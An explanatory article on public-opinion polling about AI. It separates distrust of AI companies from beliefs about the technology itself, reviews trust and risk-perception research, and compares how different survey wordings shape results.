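# Separating distrust of tech companies from beliefs about AI itself in surveys

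## What are the two attitudes, and where do polls mix them?

Surveys of public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) measure at least two attitudes, one toward the technology and one toward the companies that build it. In the United States, where pollsters have done most of this work, large majorities of adults distrust the people who run AI companies, and large majorities also fear AI or want the government to regulate it. These attitudes can exist separately, although commentators often treat the results as a single mood. A person can think AI is dangerous no matter who controls it, think it is harmless but loathe the company that owns it, or dislike big companies in general and have no particular view of AI.

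One American poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, covers fear of the technology, trust in the industry's leaders and support for safety rules. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults over four days that month, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The table paraphrases six of the poll's items, each a single question with its answer options.

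| Subject of the item | Result | What an answer is about |
|---|---|---|
| Whether future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% concerned, 25% not | The technology |
| AI's effect on day-to-day life | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm | The technology |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% little or none, 24% some or a lot | The firms |
| The bigger worry: humans using AI to do harm, or autonomous AI agents doing harm | 52% humans, 33% agents | The technology, with two different culprits |
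| Whether the US should establish guardrails for AI systems | 91% important, 7% not | Mostly the technology |
| Requiring companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose | Either or both |

The last row is a mixed item because an answer could express either distrust of companies or a belief about the technology. Four people could support the requirement for different reasons. One expects advanced AI to be dangerous whoever builds it, and wants a check on it. Another thinks the technology is manageable but doubts that its makers would test it honestly, and supports the requirement only because it includes the word "independent". A third would want outside standards for any large company, whether a meatpacker or an AI lab. The fourth likes AI and trusts the firms, but supports safety standards much as people support crash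 tests for cars. All four are in the 86%, and we can't tell their reasons apart from their answers.

The clause about slowing development does not help much. It makes supporters appear to accept a loss to get the benefit, but most respondents presumably don't see slower development as a loss. In the same poll, 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted a slowdown.

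The guardrails item comes closer to measuring attitudes toward AI itself, because it refers to AI systems and doesn't mention companies. The five-point gap between its 91% and the 86% can't be attributed to naming companies, because the guardrails item also measured importance rather than support and included no warning about slower development.

The 52–33 split separates misuse of AI from AI acting on its own, but it doesn't show what people think of the developers. "Humans" in that item could mean scammers, terrorists, a foreign army, or AI executives, and Quinnipiac did not ask which. The item also doesn't measure how worried people are. It made them choose between two dangers, so a person who picked human misuse may be nearly as frightened of AI agents.

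Polls on AI regulation often mix the two attitudes in a single item. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports 89% support for "requiring AI companies to publicly disclose the results of safety testing", the same share for independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% for letting the federal government block a risky one. The nine-point difference between disclosure and blocking doesn't separate the two attitudes, even though disclosure seems aimed at secretive companies and blocking at dangerous machines, because answers about blocking also depend on trust in the federal government.

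### Three attitudes, and an item for each

Sorting out these answers requires three categories, because the people who build AI are also businesses.

*General distrust of business* is a low opinion of large companies, whatever they make. A good survey question for measuring it doesn't mention AI, such as "How much confidence do you have in big business?"

*Distrust of AI developers* is the belief that the firms building AI will not act safely, honestly or in the public interest. In November, the polling company YouGov asked Americans to rate the trustworthiness of "the leaders of major AI companies" (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). Quinnipiac's trust question also asks about leaders rather than firms, so some of the answers to both polls may reflect feelings about a few famous executives.

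*Beliefs about AI itself* are the benefits and harms a person expects from the technology, whoever builds it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release from March, has several questions about these beliefs alone, such as whether AI will do more good than harm in health care. Answers to such questions can still reflect distrust of companies, since a person may expect harm from AI because careless firms are building it.

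Some items fall between the categories. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The item concerns businesses that use AI, including banks, hospitals and supermarkets, so a low rating could come from any of the three attitudes. The result therefore doesn't confirm Quinnipiac's similar finding that 24% had some or a lot of trust in AI companies' leaders.

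The word "trust" makes the two attitudes especially easy to confuse. In March, 76% of Quinnipiac University Poll respondents thought they could trust information generated by AI only some of the time or hardly ever. In the same survey, 76% thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI, and in September, 74% had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. The first figure is about whether AI gives accurate information, the second is about businesses of all kinds, and only the third is about the people who run AI companies. A headline writer could report any of them as three-quarters of Americans distrusting AI.

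### What published percentages leave out

A topline is the published percentage for each answer to an item. Pollsters also use the word for the whole document that lists those percentages, which can include details of method that a news story leaves out. For example, the topline from Pew Research Center (2026) includes a programming note that the first two answer options swap places and the last stays put on an item about the increased use of AI in daily life. Pollsters rotate options like this because some people favor an answer for its position on the list.

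Toplines also show how strongly people feel, which is lost when headlines combine answers. Quinnipiac's 73% includes 38% who were very concerned about human survival and 35% who were somewhat concerned. The 74% who distrust AI leaders include 45% of all respondents who had no trust at all. The totals are almost equal, but more people chose the most negative answer about the leaders than about the technology.

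Topline results don't show how many people gave both answers, so the 73% of adults concerned about human survival and the 74% who distrust AI leaders may not be the same people. The share who hold both attitudes could be anywhere from 47% to 73%. It can't be lower than 47% because the two figures add up to 147%, which is 47 points more than the whole population. If the two attitudes were unrelated, about 54% would hold both (0.73 × 0.74). At the minimum overlap, about a quarter of adults would be concerned about survival without distrusting AI leaders, and another quarter would distrust the leaders without being concerned about survival.

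Measuring the actual overlap requires breaking down the answers to one item by the answers to the other, which published tables seldom do for these two attitudes. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a topline report covering two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, breaks its results down by party, age and how much people use AI. Quinnipiac's March tables do break down one attitude item by another. Of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. A similar table with trust in AI leaders in place of knowledge would show the size of the overlap, but not whether either attitude produces the other.

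A split-sample experiment can show how a question's wording affects the answers. The pollster divides the sample at random and gives each part a different version of the question. Half might read that "companies developing AI" must meet independent safety standards, while the other half reads an otherwise identical question about "AI systems". Because the split is random, any gap larger than sampling error is due to the wording. The method needs large samples. In a poll the size of Quinnipiac's, which had a margin of error of 3.5 points, each half would have a margin of about 5 points and the gap between the halves a margin of about 7, at least for answers near 50%. A real difference of four or five points could easily go undetected.

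Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, creates a different problem. If a survey asks people whether they agree or disagree that "AI companies cannot be trusted" and that "AI is dangerous", those inclined to agree with things will agree with both, and the two attitudes will look more closely linked than they are. Asking people whether AI does more good than harm or more harm than good largely avoids this, since neither answer amounts to agreeing with a statement.

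### Two readings of the backlash

The data don't show why people are hostile to AI, so writers on the public mood have offered two interpretations. Some say people are hostile to billionaires and elites, and to AI as their latest project. Others say people fear specific harms from the technology: lost jobs, lost privacy and higher electricity bills.

The best-known version of the anti-elite reading is the journalist Jasmine Sun's *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, April 2026). Sun defines "AI populism" as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted", pushed by out-of-touch billionaires onto an unwilling public. In Sun's account, AI populists care little whether ChatGPT is useful or self-driving taxis are safer; they object to who is imposing the change and for what purpose. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026)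 quotes the definition and applies it to the backlash as a whole.

The technology writer Brian Merchant, quoted at length in Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (2026), doubts that AI populism is a new worldview. He thinks most people see AI as an extension of an already unequal system, so AI populism is just populism. The blog itself argues that people in English-speaking countries judge AI through memories of deindustrialization, housing inflation and stagnant wages. It attributes the greater optimism about AI in China to greater trust in elites there. That is speculation, but the contrast between countries is a reason for caution in interpreting American polls. Worldwide, 59% of respondents expected more good than harm from AI in 2025, according to Stanford data in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026).

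No single text sets out the specific-harms reading, and its support comes mostly from poll results. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) summarizes a Fox News survey in which 63% of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 13% thought it helps. More voters also thought it hurts than helps job creation (56% to 21%), the national economy (42% to 27%), and people's daily lives, though the last margin was only five points. Quinnipiac's March results also varied by topic. Respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in education by 64% to 27%, but they divided almost evenly on health care, 45% to 43%.

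People are more negative about AI on some subjects than on others, which we wouldn't expect if they were only expressing anger at billionaires. This is evidence against the strongest anti-elite reading, in which AI's usefulness is irrelevant to their answers. It is weaker evidence against a milder version, because Fox found the most pessimism about privacy and jobs, where people also have the most reason to blame a company's decisions.

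Worries about jobs are the hardest to assign to one attitude. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota who pictures self-driving trucks running around the clock on the interstate and fears for his livelihood, and to a science teacher in Utah who complains that the government lets AI companies "do whatever they want". The driver talks about what the machines will do, while the teacher talks about the firms and the president who will not regulate them. Yet companies decide on layoffs, which Sun counts among the elite aims that AI populists resist. The fear of job losses is also not mainly personal. In March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that it might make their own obsolete.

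Opposition to data centers, the large computing sites on which AI runs, is just as ambiguous. Sun treats it as a form of AI populism. Quinnipiac University Poll asked opponents for their reasons but listed only three, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Someone who did not want a tech billionaire's building next door could not give that as a reason, so the figures are weaker evidence of concern about specific harms than they appear. Open-ended questions avoid this problem. *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), from the consultancy Slingshot Strategies, used them to ask which AI companies people trust and why.

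A single person can also hold both views. In April a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Sun sees the attack as a sign of anti-elite anger but admits not knowing the motive. According to Sun, the suspect had written a post that described AI as a threat to human existence and called AI executives psychopaths who gamble with other people's lives.

The distinction matters to lawmakers because distrust of the companies calls for rules on how they behave and who profits, while fear of the technology calls for limits on the systems themselves, whoever runs them. Quinnipiac published its September results the day after President Trump announced that AI companies would police themselves on safety, through voluntary measures that include third-party assessments of their models. People who mainly fear what AI will do might accept that arrangement if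 the assessments were rigorous, but people who distrust the companies have little reason to accept voluntary commitments that the companies can withdraw.

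## How could distrust of companies and fear of AI affect each other?

Suppose a pollster found that people who distrust AI companies are also more afraid of AI. The distrust might have caused the fear, the fear might have caused the distrust, or something else might have caused both. The table lists four simple possibilities. Each implies a different way to reduce the fear and should produce a different pattern in survey answers.

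| What is going on | What would reduce fear of AI | What a survey should show |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of AI developers makes AI seem riskier | Better behavior by the companies, or closer supervision of them | Most fear where people rely on the developers for their safety |
| Fear of AI makes its developers seem less trustworthy | Evidence that the technology is safe | Less trust after bad news about AI, even in companies that had no part in it |
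| A general like or dislike of AI produces both answers | Anything that makes people like AI more, such as a product they enjoy | Fear and distrust together with low expectations of AI's benefits |
| A wider outlook, such as distrust of institutions, produces both answers | Little that AI companies could do | Fear of AI and distrust of its developers together with distrust of banks, newspapers and Congress |

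Several of these explanations could be true at once. Risk researchers debated the same possibilities in the early 2000s, mostly using surveys of Europeans about genetically modified (GM) food. The size of the effects may not carry over to Americans' views of AI, partly because shoppers can avoid GM food more easily than workers can avoid AI, but the problem of telling the explanations apart is the same.

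### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

The idea that distrust makes a technology seem riskier owes much to the psychologist Michael Siegrist. *The influence of trust and perceptions of risks and benefits* (2000) used his survey of 1,001 Swiss citizens aged 18 to 74 to test a model of how people come to accept gene technology. In the model, people who trust the institutions that use the technology see more benefit and less risk in it, and these two judgments determine whether they accept it. The model fitted the data very well. However, women saw less benefit in gene technology than men did and accepted it less, even though they reported more trust, so something other than trust must have mattered a good deal.

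Most people cannot inspect a reactor or a gene laboratory, so they may judge its risks by whether they trust the people in charge. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, tested this by having 91 people rate 25 hazardous technologies and activities. Trust in the authorities correlated strongly with low perceived risk for hazards that people knew little about, but not significantly for hazards they knew well. If this pattern holds generally, trust should matter a great deal for how people judge the risks of AI, because hardly anyone can check a company's safety tests.

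Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) did not find support for the part about knowledge when they repeated the study in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, which covered 33 risks and 1,070 people (German and Dutch students and American online workers). People with more trust in the authorities still saw less risk, with a correlation of −0.22, so trust accounted for about 5% of the variation between people. The link was slightly stronger among those who felt knowledgeable (a standardized effect of −0.18, against −0.15 among those who did not), but that difference is too small to matter much in practice. The original theory had predicted a large difference in the opposite direction.

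In an unplanned analysis, Pauer and colleagues found that trust mattered more to people who felt they had too little control over a risk, though this difference was also tiny (−0.13 against −0.10). The finding could apply to AI, since many people feel that companies are forcing it on them, but AI was not among the 33 risks studied. The trust question was about the authorities who regulate each risk, so the results may be weak evidence about trust in the companies that create it.

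Measuring trust before people react to a danger would give better evidence that trust comes first. Pauer and colleagues cite one case in which trust in experts and decision-makers, measured five months before the Fukushima nuclear accident, predicted how people responded to the risk afterward. The accident can't have caused the earlier trust, but people who already liked nuclear power may have trusted its managers beforehand and stayed calmer afterward for that reason.

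Researchers have since applied Siegrist's model to other fields, including nanotechnology and financial technology, according to *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*. *Is AI Food a Gimmick or the Future Direction of Food Production?* reports that people who trust the institutions that use or regulate nanotechnology in food tend to see less risk in it. All four explanations in the table would predict that correlation.

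### Trust as a consequence of attitudes

Other researchers think people's attitudes to a technology mostly shape their trust, rather than the reverse. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl, 2003) reports an experiment with 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. The researchers first measured what participants thought of genetic modification in food. Participants then read information attributed to an industry association, a consumer organization or a government source, and evaluated GM beer or yogurt. Their perceptions of the source contributed very little to attitude change, whereas information from a trusted source should be more persuasive if trust drives attitudes. People's existing attitudes to GM food seemed to determine how far they trusted the source.

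This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers could assign the source at random, but not the attitudes that people already had, so the finding that attitudes drive trust depends on a statistical model. The information also barely changed anyone's attitude, so there was little change that trust could explain. Finally, participants were judging who gave them information about the food, but they might have cared more about who was responsible for keeping it safe.

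Research on nuclear power gives another reason to think that perceived danger lowers trust. *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) describes an earlier finding by the psychologist Paul Slovic that bad events at nuclear plants reduce trust much more than good events increase it. If AI follows the same pattern, one accident could reduce trust in its developers by more than years of safe operation could restore. But people with firm opinions may resist such changes. Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey of 396 people in Norwich, England, found that respondents tended to interpret events to fit what they already thought about genetically modified food.

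Eiser, Miles and Frewer argued in 2002 that trust and perceived risk may both express a more general attitude to a technology. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared this view with Siegrist's, using three sets of data on British attitudes to GM food. Part of the comparison used partial correlations, which show whether two answers still go together among people who gave the same answer to a third question. The two theories predict different results:

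- If trust affects acceptance only by changing perceived risk, then trust and acceptance should be unrelated among people who see the same risk.
- If a general attitude, measured by acceptance, shapes both trust and perceived risk, then those two should be unrelated among people who are equally accepting.

Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded that people's trust reflected how acceptable they found GM food, rather than causing them to accept it. They also found that "affect", a general good or bad feeling about the technology, accounted for much of what trust, acceptance, perceived risk and perceived benefit had in common.

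Partial correlations can show which of three attitudes connects the other two, but not what causes what. Trust might lower perceived risk, which in turn makes people accept the technology. Or perceived risk might come first and reduce both trust and acceptance. In both cases, trust and acceptance are unrelated among people who see the same risk. Regressions on AI surveys have the same limitation.

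### When something else lies behind both

A correlation between trust in companies and acceptance of their technology tells us little about which affects the other. *On the Impact of Trust on Consumer Willingness to Purchase GM Food* (Rousselière and Rousselière, 2009) analyzed answers from 12,320 people in a European survey from late 2005. It estimated that people who trusted industry as a source of information on biotechnology were 14% more likely than average to be willing to buy GM food. It also estimated that willing buyers were 14% more likely than average to trust industry. By the rules of probability, these two figures have to match, because they describe the same association.

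The survey also shows that people can accept a technology without trusting the industry behind it. Only 12% of respondents trusted industry to tell the truth about biotechnology, but 64% said they would buy GM food for at least one of the reasons offered, such as fewer pesticide residues. So at least 52% would buy it but didn't name industry as a trusted source. Respondents chose trusted sources from a list, so leaving industry out doesn't necessarily mean they distrusted it. The purchases were also hypothetical.

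Rousselière and Rousselière found that trust and willingness to buy were still linked after they adjusted for age, education, politics, knowledge and other factors. They suggest that something else, such as a general attitude to biotechnology, may have caused both.

A general readiness to trust is one possible explanation. In one survey, people who trusted industry were about 40% more likely than average to trust environmental groups too, even though the two were often on opposite sides of the GM debate. Perhaps some people are more trusting, or tick more boxes. But answers about trust in the various groups were too weakly related to suggest a single outlook. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely answers to a set of items are related, was only 0.40 for the trust items, compared with 0.71 for a set of knowledge questions in the same survey.

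Another possible influence is a person's view of technology in general. According to a summary by Rousselière and Rousselière, Pardo and colleagues used a 1996 European survey to argue that broad optimism or pessimism about technology comes before opinions about particular uses of it and affects how people take in new information.

The economist Paul Krugman points out in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* (2026) that 71% of Americans told Pew in 2015 that technology companies had a positive effect on the country, while only 17% said negative. That goodwill had gone by 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Fear of chatbots can't have caused this loss of trust, because it happened before most people had heard of chatbots. But the timing doesn't show that the loss of trust caused the fear. The figures also cover technology companies in general, so they don't measure distrust of AI developers.

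Distrust of companies and fear of AI may also reinforce each other. Eiser (2004), in *Public Perception of Risk*, a review for the British government's Foresight program, observes that we more readily accept the opinions of people we like, and we like people more when they share our opinions. Someone who fears AI may therefore listen to its critics and discount reassurance from its makers, which keeps the fear going. Avoiding AI products also sustains the fear, because people who avoid them never find out whether they were dangerous. After a few years, even the person who holds both attitudes may be unable to say which came first.

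None of these studies can show how much trust matters for AI. Siegrist's (2021) review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, concludes that the importance of trust varies between hazards and groups of people, and that surveys provide limited information about causes. Experiments that vary who builds or uses an AI system can test the effect of the developer more directly.

### Why distrust can be a good reason for fear

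If distrust of companies does make people more afraid of AI, that isn't necessarily a bias, because the harm a dangerous technology does depends partly on who manages it.

Suppose two people agree that there is a 20% chance of a dangerous AI system arising. One thinks the developers would have a 10% chance of failing to contain it, which makes the risk of disaster 2% (20% × 10%). The other thinks they would have a 50% chance of failing, which makes the risk 10%. The second person's estimate is five times as high, although the two disagree only about the companies and not about the technology.

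Because the two probabilities multiply, distrust raises the perceived risk more for people who already think AI could be dangerous. If the probability of a dangerous system were 0.02, the same fall in trust would raise the risk only from 0.2% to 1%. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is impossible has no reason to fear a disaster, even if they think the developers are dishonest.

We also can't infer a person's beliefs from their overall level of fear. One person who sees a 10% risk might think that a dangerous system has a 20% chance of arising and that its developers would fail to contain it half the time. Another might be certain that a dangerous system will arise but trust the developers to contain it nine times out of ten. A poll that asked only how worried they were about AI would put them in the same group, though they would probably want different laws.

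Someone might dislike AI companies because their founders are too rich. The founders' wealth alone isn't evidence about whether the companies can contain a dangerous system, so it gives no reason to raise an estimate of the risk from 2% to 10%. If the dislike still leads this person to tell a pollster that AI threatens human survival, it has distorted the answer.

It is often hard to say which kind of distrust a person has. Krugman attributes the public's turn against technology companies partly to the harm done by social media and partly to worsening products, and adds that people associate AI with the growing wealth and power of its backers. The harm done by social media seems relevant to safety, since it suggests how companies behave when a profitable product hurts people. Worse products are less relevant, and wealth is hardly relevant unless it lets the companies escape regulation. According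 to Eiser, trust in those who control a risk can depend on their competence, values and honesty. These three criteria are useful for sorting such complaints, and a complaint that bears on none of them is probably just dislike.

### Why distrust can also reduce fear

The public also gets information about AI from AI executives, and some of it is frightening. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years. People in the industry have also warned of human extinction. Someone who distrusts the executives might become more afraid, thinking they would be careless with a dangerous system, or less afraid, thinking they are exaggerating the danger.

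AI companies have plausible commercial motives for exaggerating AI's dangers. Krugman thinks they made apocalyptic predictions partly to impress Wall Street and raise money, and partly to frighten businesses into adopting AI before their competitors did. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) adds that talk of danger supports the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely. After Amodei repeated a warning about jobs just as Anthropic was unveiling a powerful new model, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026).

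One objection is that companies now have less motive to play up AI risk. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech…*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, argues that AI companies certainly no longer need doomsday fears to attract investors and engineers, if they ever did. One commenter nevertheless thought Altman's conduct was consistent with playing up the risk to win funding and support, then playing it down once that became more profitable, but doubted that most people who warn about AI behave this way. Even when a warning benefits a company, it can still be true.

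Eiser notes that people are less likely to trust a communicator who seems to have a stake in calling something safe or dangerous, but disclosing evidence that damages one's own interests tends to increase trust. So the effect of a warning from an AI executive depends on what people think the executive gains from it. The warning looks like an honest admission to people who think fear drives customers away, but like an advertisement to those who think fear attracts investors.

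Suppose both people in the earlier example start with a probability of 0.2 that a dangerous system will arise, and then hear an executive warn of disaster. The first trusts executives, and expects them to give such a warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the warning should raise this person's estimate to about 0.69, which is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08). The second thinks executives would give the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, because it is good marketing, so this person's estimate stays at 0.2.

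The second person may now be more or less afraid than the first, depending on how badly they think the developers would handle a dangerous system. The trusting person, who expects containment to fail with probability 0.1, now sees a risk of about 7%. The distrustful person still sees a 10% risk if they put the probability of failure at 0.5, but only 6% if they put it at 0.3. Distrust could therefore be associated with more fear or less. If a survey found no correlation between the two, distrust might still have large effects on fear that cancel out.

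In Krugman's account, the companies exaggerated their warnings for money, the public believed them, and the result was a backlash the companies had not expected. The polling fits this account better than the idea that most people dismiss the warnings. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that a Politico poll in September found that most Americans accept AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Since about three-quarters of Americans distrust those leaders, many must believe in the danger but distrust the people warning about it. Some of them may have got the idea from scientists, films or using AI.

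Polls on AI seldom ask people why they think executives give these warnings, so it is hard to tell how many see them as marketing. This also makes a lack of fear hard to interpret, because the Quinnipiac respondents who were not concerned about human survival could include both people who trust the companies to keep AI safe and people who distrust them so much that they dismiss the warnings as marketing.

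## How much does the wording of a question change what people say about AI?

Two large polls in 2025 seemed to conflict on whether Americans like AI. In March and April, Ipsos (2025) found that 42% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, while 41% disagreed. In June, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, while only 10% were more excited than concerned. The gap is more likely due to the wording of the questions than to a collapse in opinion during the ten weeks between the polls, because Pew's figures had hardly moved since 2023.

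| | Ipsos | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks" | "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel…" |
| What people judge | Products and services | A change in daily life |
| Terms | Practical | Emotional |
| Answers | Agree or disagree | More excited, more concerned, or equally both |
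| US result | 42% agree, 41% disagree | 10% more excited, 50% more concerned, 38% equally both |

### Why the two polls disagreed

The Ipsos item is about things people can buy or use, and perhaps stop using, while Pew's is about a change that may happen to them whether they want it or not. Ipsos also asked people to agree with a favorable statement, so acquiescence should push its result in AI's favor. Neither item mentions the companies that develop AI.

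Pew's middle option, which 38% of respondents chose, can't alone account for the gap between the Pew and Ipsos results. If Pew had removed it and every one of those people had picked "more excited", the result would have been 50% concerned to 48% excited, still slightly less favorable than the Ipsos result. Some of them would surely have picked "more concerned" instead.

The emotional terms seem to matter a good deal. When Ipsos asked the same respondents whether AI products and services made them nervous, 64% of Americans said yes and 28% said no. Only 38% said these products made them excited, and 53% said they did not. So a sample that split evenly on the benefits of AI products was much more nervous than excited about them. These views are compatible, since an office worker might find a chatbot useful for drafting letters and still worry that it will take over the job.

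Asking in practical terms doesn't guarantee an even split, because the subject of the question also matters. In the Pew survey, 57% rated the risks of AI "for society as a whole" as high or very high, and 25% rated its benefits that highly. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked in April 2025 about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives, 44% expected more harm than good and 38% expected more good than harm, which is much closer to the Ipsos result than to Pew's. The near-ties that spring came from practical questions about products or daily life, while questions about feelings or society drew clearly negative answers.

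Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports a question about AI's impact on society that let people call it mixed. Most did, but 35% called it negative and only 10% positive, so Ipsos' American respondents are not simply more positive about AI than Pew's.

### Five polls with a negative lead

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), written for the website Our World in Data, compares five American surveys from 2026 that used different questions. One is the survey behind Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

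| Survey | Question | Negative | Positive | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% | 37% equally both |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% equal amounts |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | 11% no opinion |
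| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years | 39% | 18% | 35% equal, 8% not sure |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, October | Whether AI is a good or bad thing for society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" | Milder answers omitted |

More people were negative than positive in every survey. The gap ranged from 21 points in the Quinnipiac and Annenberg polls to 43 in Pew's, excluding the Ipsos question, for which the table shows only the strongest answers. Wording affected the positive share, which ranged from 9% to 34%, more than the negative share, which ranged from 39% to 55%.

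Gallup's middle option probably explains much of the difference between the two polls. Quinnipiac didn't offer one, and its positive share was 25 points higher than Gallup's, while its negative share was only 16 points higher. Perhaps many of the people who tell Gallup that AI does equal amounts of good and harm would lean toward good if they had to choose. But Quinnipiac asked specifically about day-to-day life, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the missing option. Still, a headline reporting that only 9% of Americans think AI does more good than harm leaves out many people with mildly favorable views.

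Pew's 9% is also easy to misread, because Pew asked whether people felt more excited or more concerned about AI. Quinnipiac asked about each feeling separately in March and found that 35% of Americans were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both.

Roser included only surveys based on probability samples, which recruit people at random, and left out polls of online panels that anyone can join. This makes the five surveys less likely to differ because of who took part, but it also excludes some polls with results more favorable to AI. Napolitan News Service, in its *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), asked whether "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. In December, 41% answered good and 40% bad, compared with 48% good and 28% bad five months earlier. Naming a familiar product may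 have made the answers more favorable. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a similar difference in an October 2025 survey of about 2,500 Americans, in which 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society but only 40.3% thought the same of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

Roser's title therefore fairly describes the five polls from 2026, but "no matter how you ask" would have been too strong a year or two earlier. Opinion has worsened since then. On Quinnipiac's question about day-to-day life, the negative lead grew from 6 points in April 2025 to 21 in March 2026. If answers to the Ipsos statement about products have shifted as much, its one-point positive lead would now be a negative lead of about 14 points.

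Changes in wording can also distort a trend, though one change to Pew's question seems to have had little effect. Roser points out that Pew's ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026, but that the 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". That phrase sounds tamer than "artificial intelligence", so it might have made the early answers more favorable. With the old wording, in November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited and 18% were more excited than concerned. With the new wording, in December 2022, the figures were 38% and 15%. The big increase came afterward, when the share of concerned people rose to 52% by August 2023 without any change to the question.

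Still, most people seem to have some real attitude toward AI, rather than making up their answers on the spot. Annenberg asked most of its respondents the same question about AI's impact on the US twice, about four months apart, and their answers correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. The correlation for how often they used AI was 0.66, so their opinions of AI were about as consistent as their reports of their own behavior.

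That attitude differs greatly between countries. According to Pew Research Center, about half of Americans are more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. South Koreans were also far more positive in response to the Ipsos statement about products, with 67% agreeing. Negative answers may not lead in other countries as they do in the United States, whichever question the pollster uses.

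### What people picture when they hear "AI"

In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven tried to explain the conflict between the Ipsos and Pew results. On October 30, 2025, it put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults, and an AI interviewer then asked what they had pictured as AI. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had imagined a futuristic AI unlike anything they used.

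Respondents' answers depended more on whose lives they considered than on what they pictured. Of those who thought only about AI's effects on individuals like themselves, 62% agreed that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% of the sample who considered at least some effects on society, only 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended "entirely" on what they were thinking about, but its study can't show that because it did not assign people at random to think about themselves or about society. Those who already disliked AI may have thought of society because AI's harms are easier to name there. The interviewer also asked for people's thoughts only after they had answered, so some may have been looking for reasons to justify their answer. And Second Raven has an interest in the result, since its article promotes such AI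 interviews as a remedy for the failings of ordinary polls.

The evidence that the second group leaned the other way, toward disagreement, is also weak. The group had only about 180 people, so the eight-point lead for disagreement has a margin of error of about 12 points, and opinion in the wider population could be evenly split. But the difference in agreement between the two groups, 62% against 31%, is far too large to be due to chance.

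The study also does not fully explain the Ipsos result. Second Raven describes its topline as familiar, but 50% of its respondents agreed and only 20% disagreed, whereas Ipsos had found 41% disagreement. Among the Second Raven respondents who had considered society, 39% disagreed. So even if everyone Ipsos surveyed had been thinking about society, Second Raven's figures would predict slightly less disagreement than Ipsos found. The two samples or their answer options must have differed in some other way.

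Better evidence comes from polls that specify whose life the question is about. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News survey in which 50% of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life but only 37% called it good for society. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers six countries and found a similar pattern. Optimists outnumbered pessimists on the personal benefits of generative AI in four countries, but pessimists outnumbered optimists on its effects on society in three, including the United States. These results support Second Raven's main idea, although Quinnipiac's 55% to 34% result shows that Americans can also be negative about AI in their own lives.

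A question about society also gives people more opportunity to think about companies. The concerns that Second Raven classed as societal included job losses, privacy, misinformation and the worry that large companies would take most of the gains. Second Raven doesn't report how many people mentioned companies, so its figures can't separate resentment of companies from fear of the technology.

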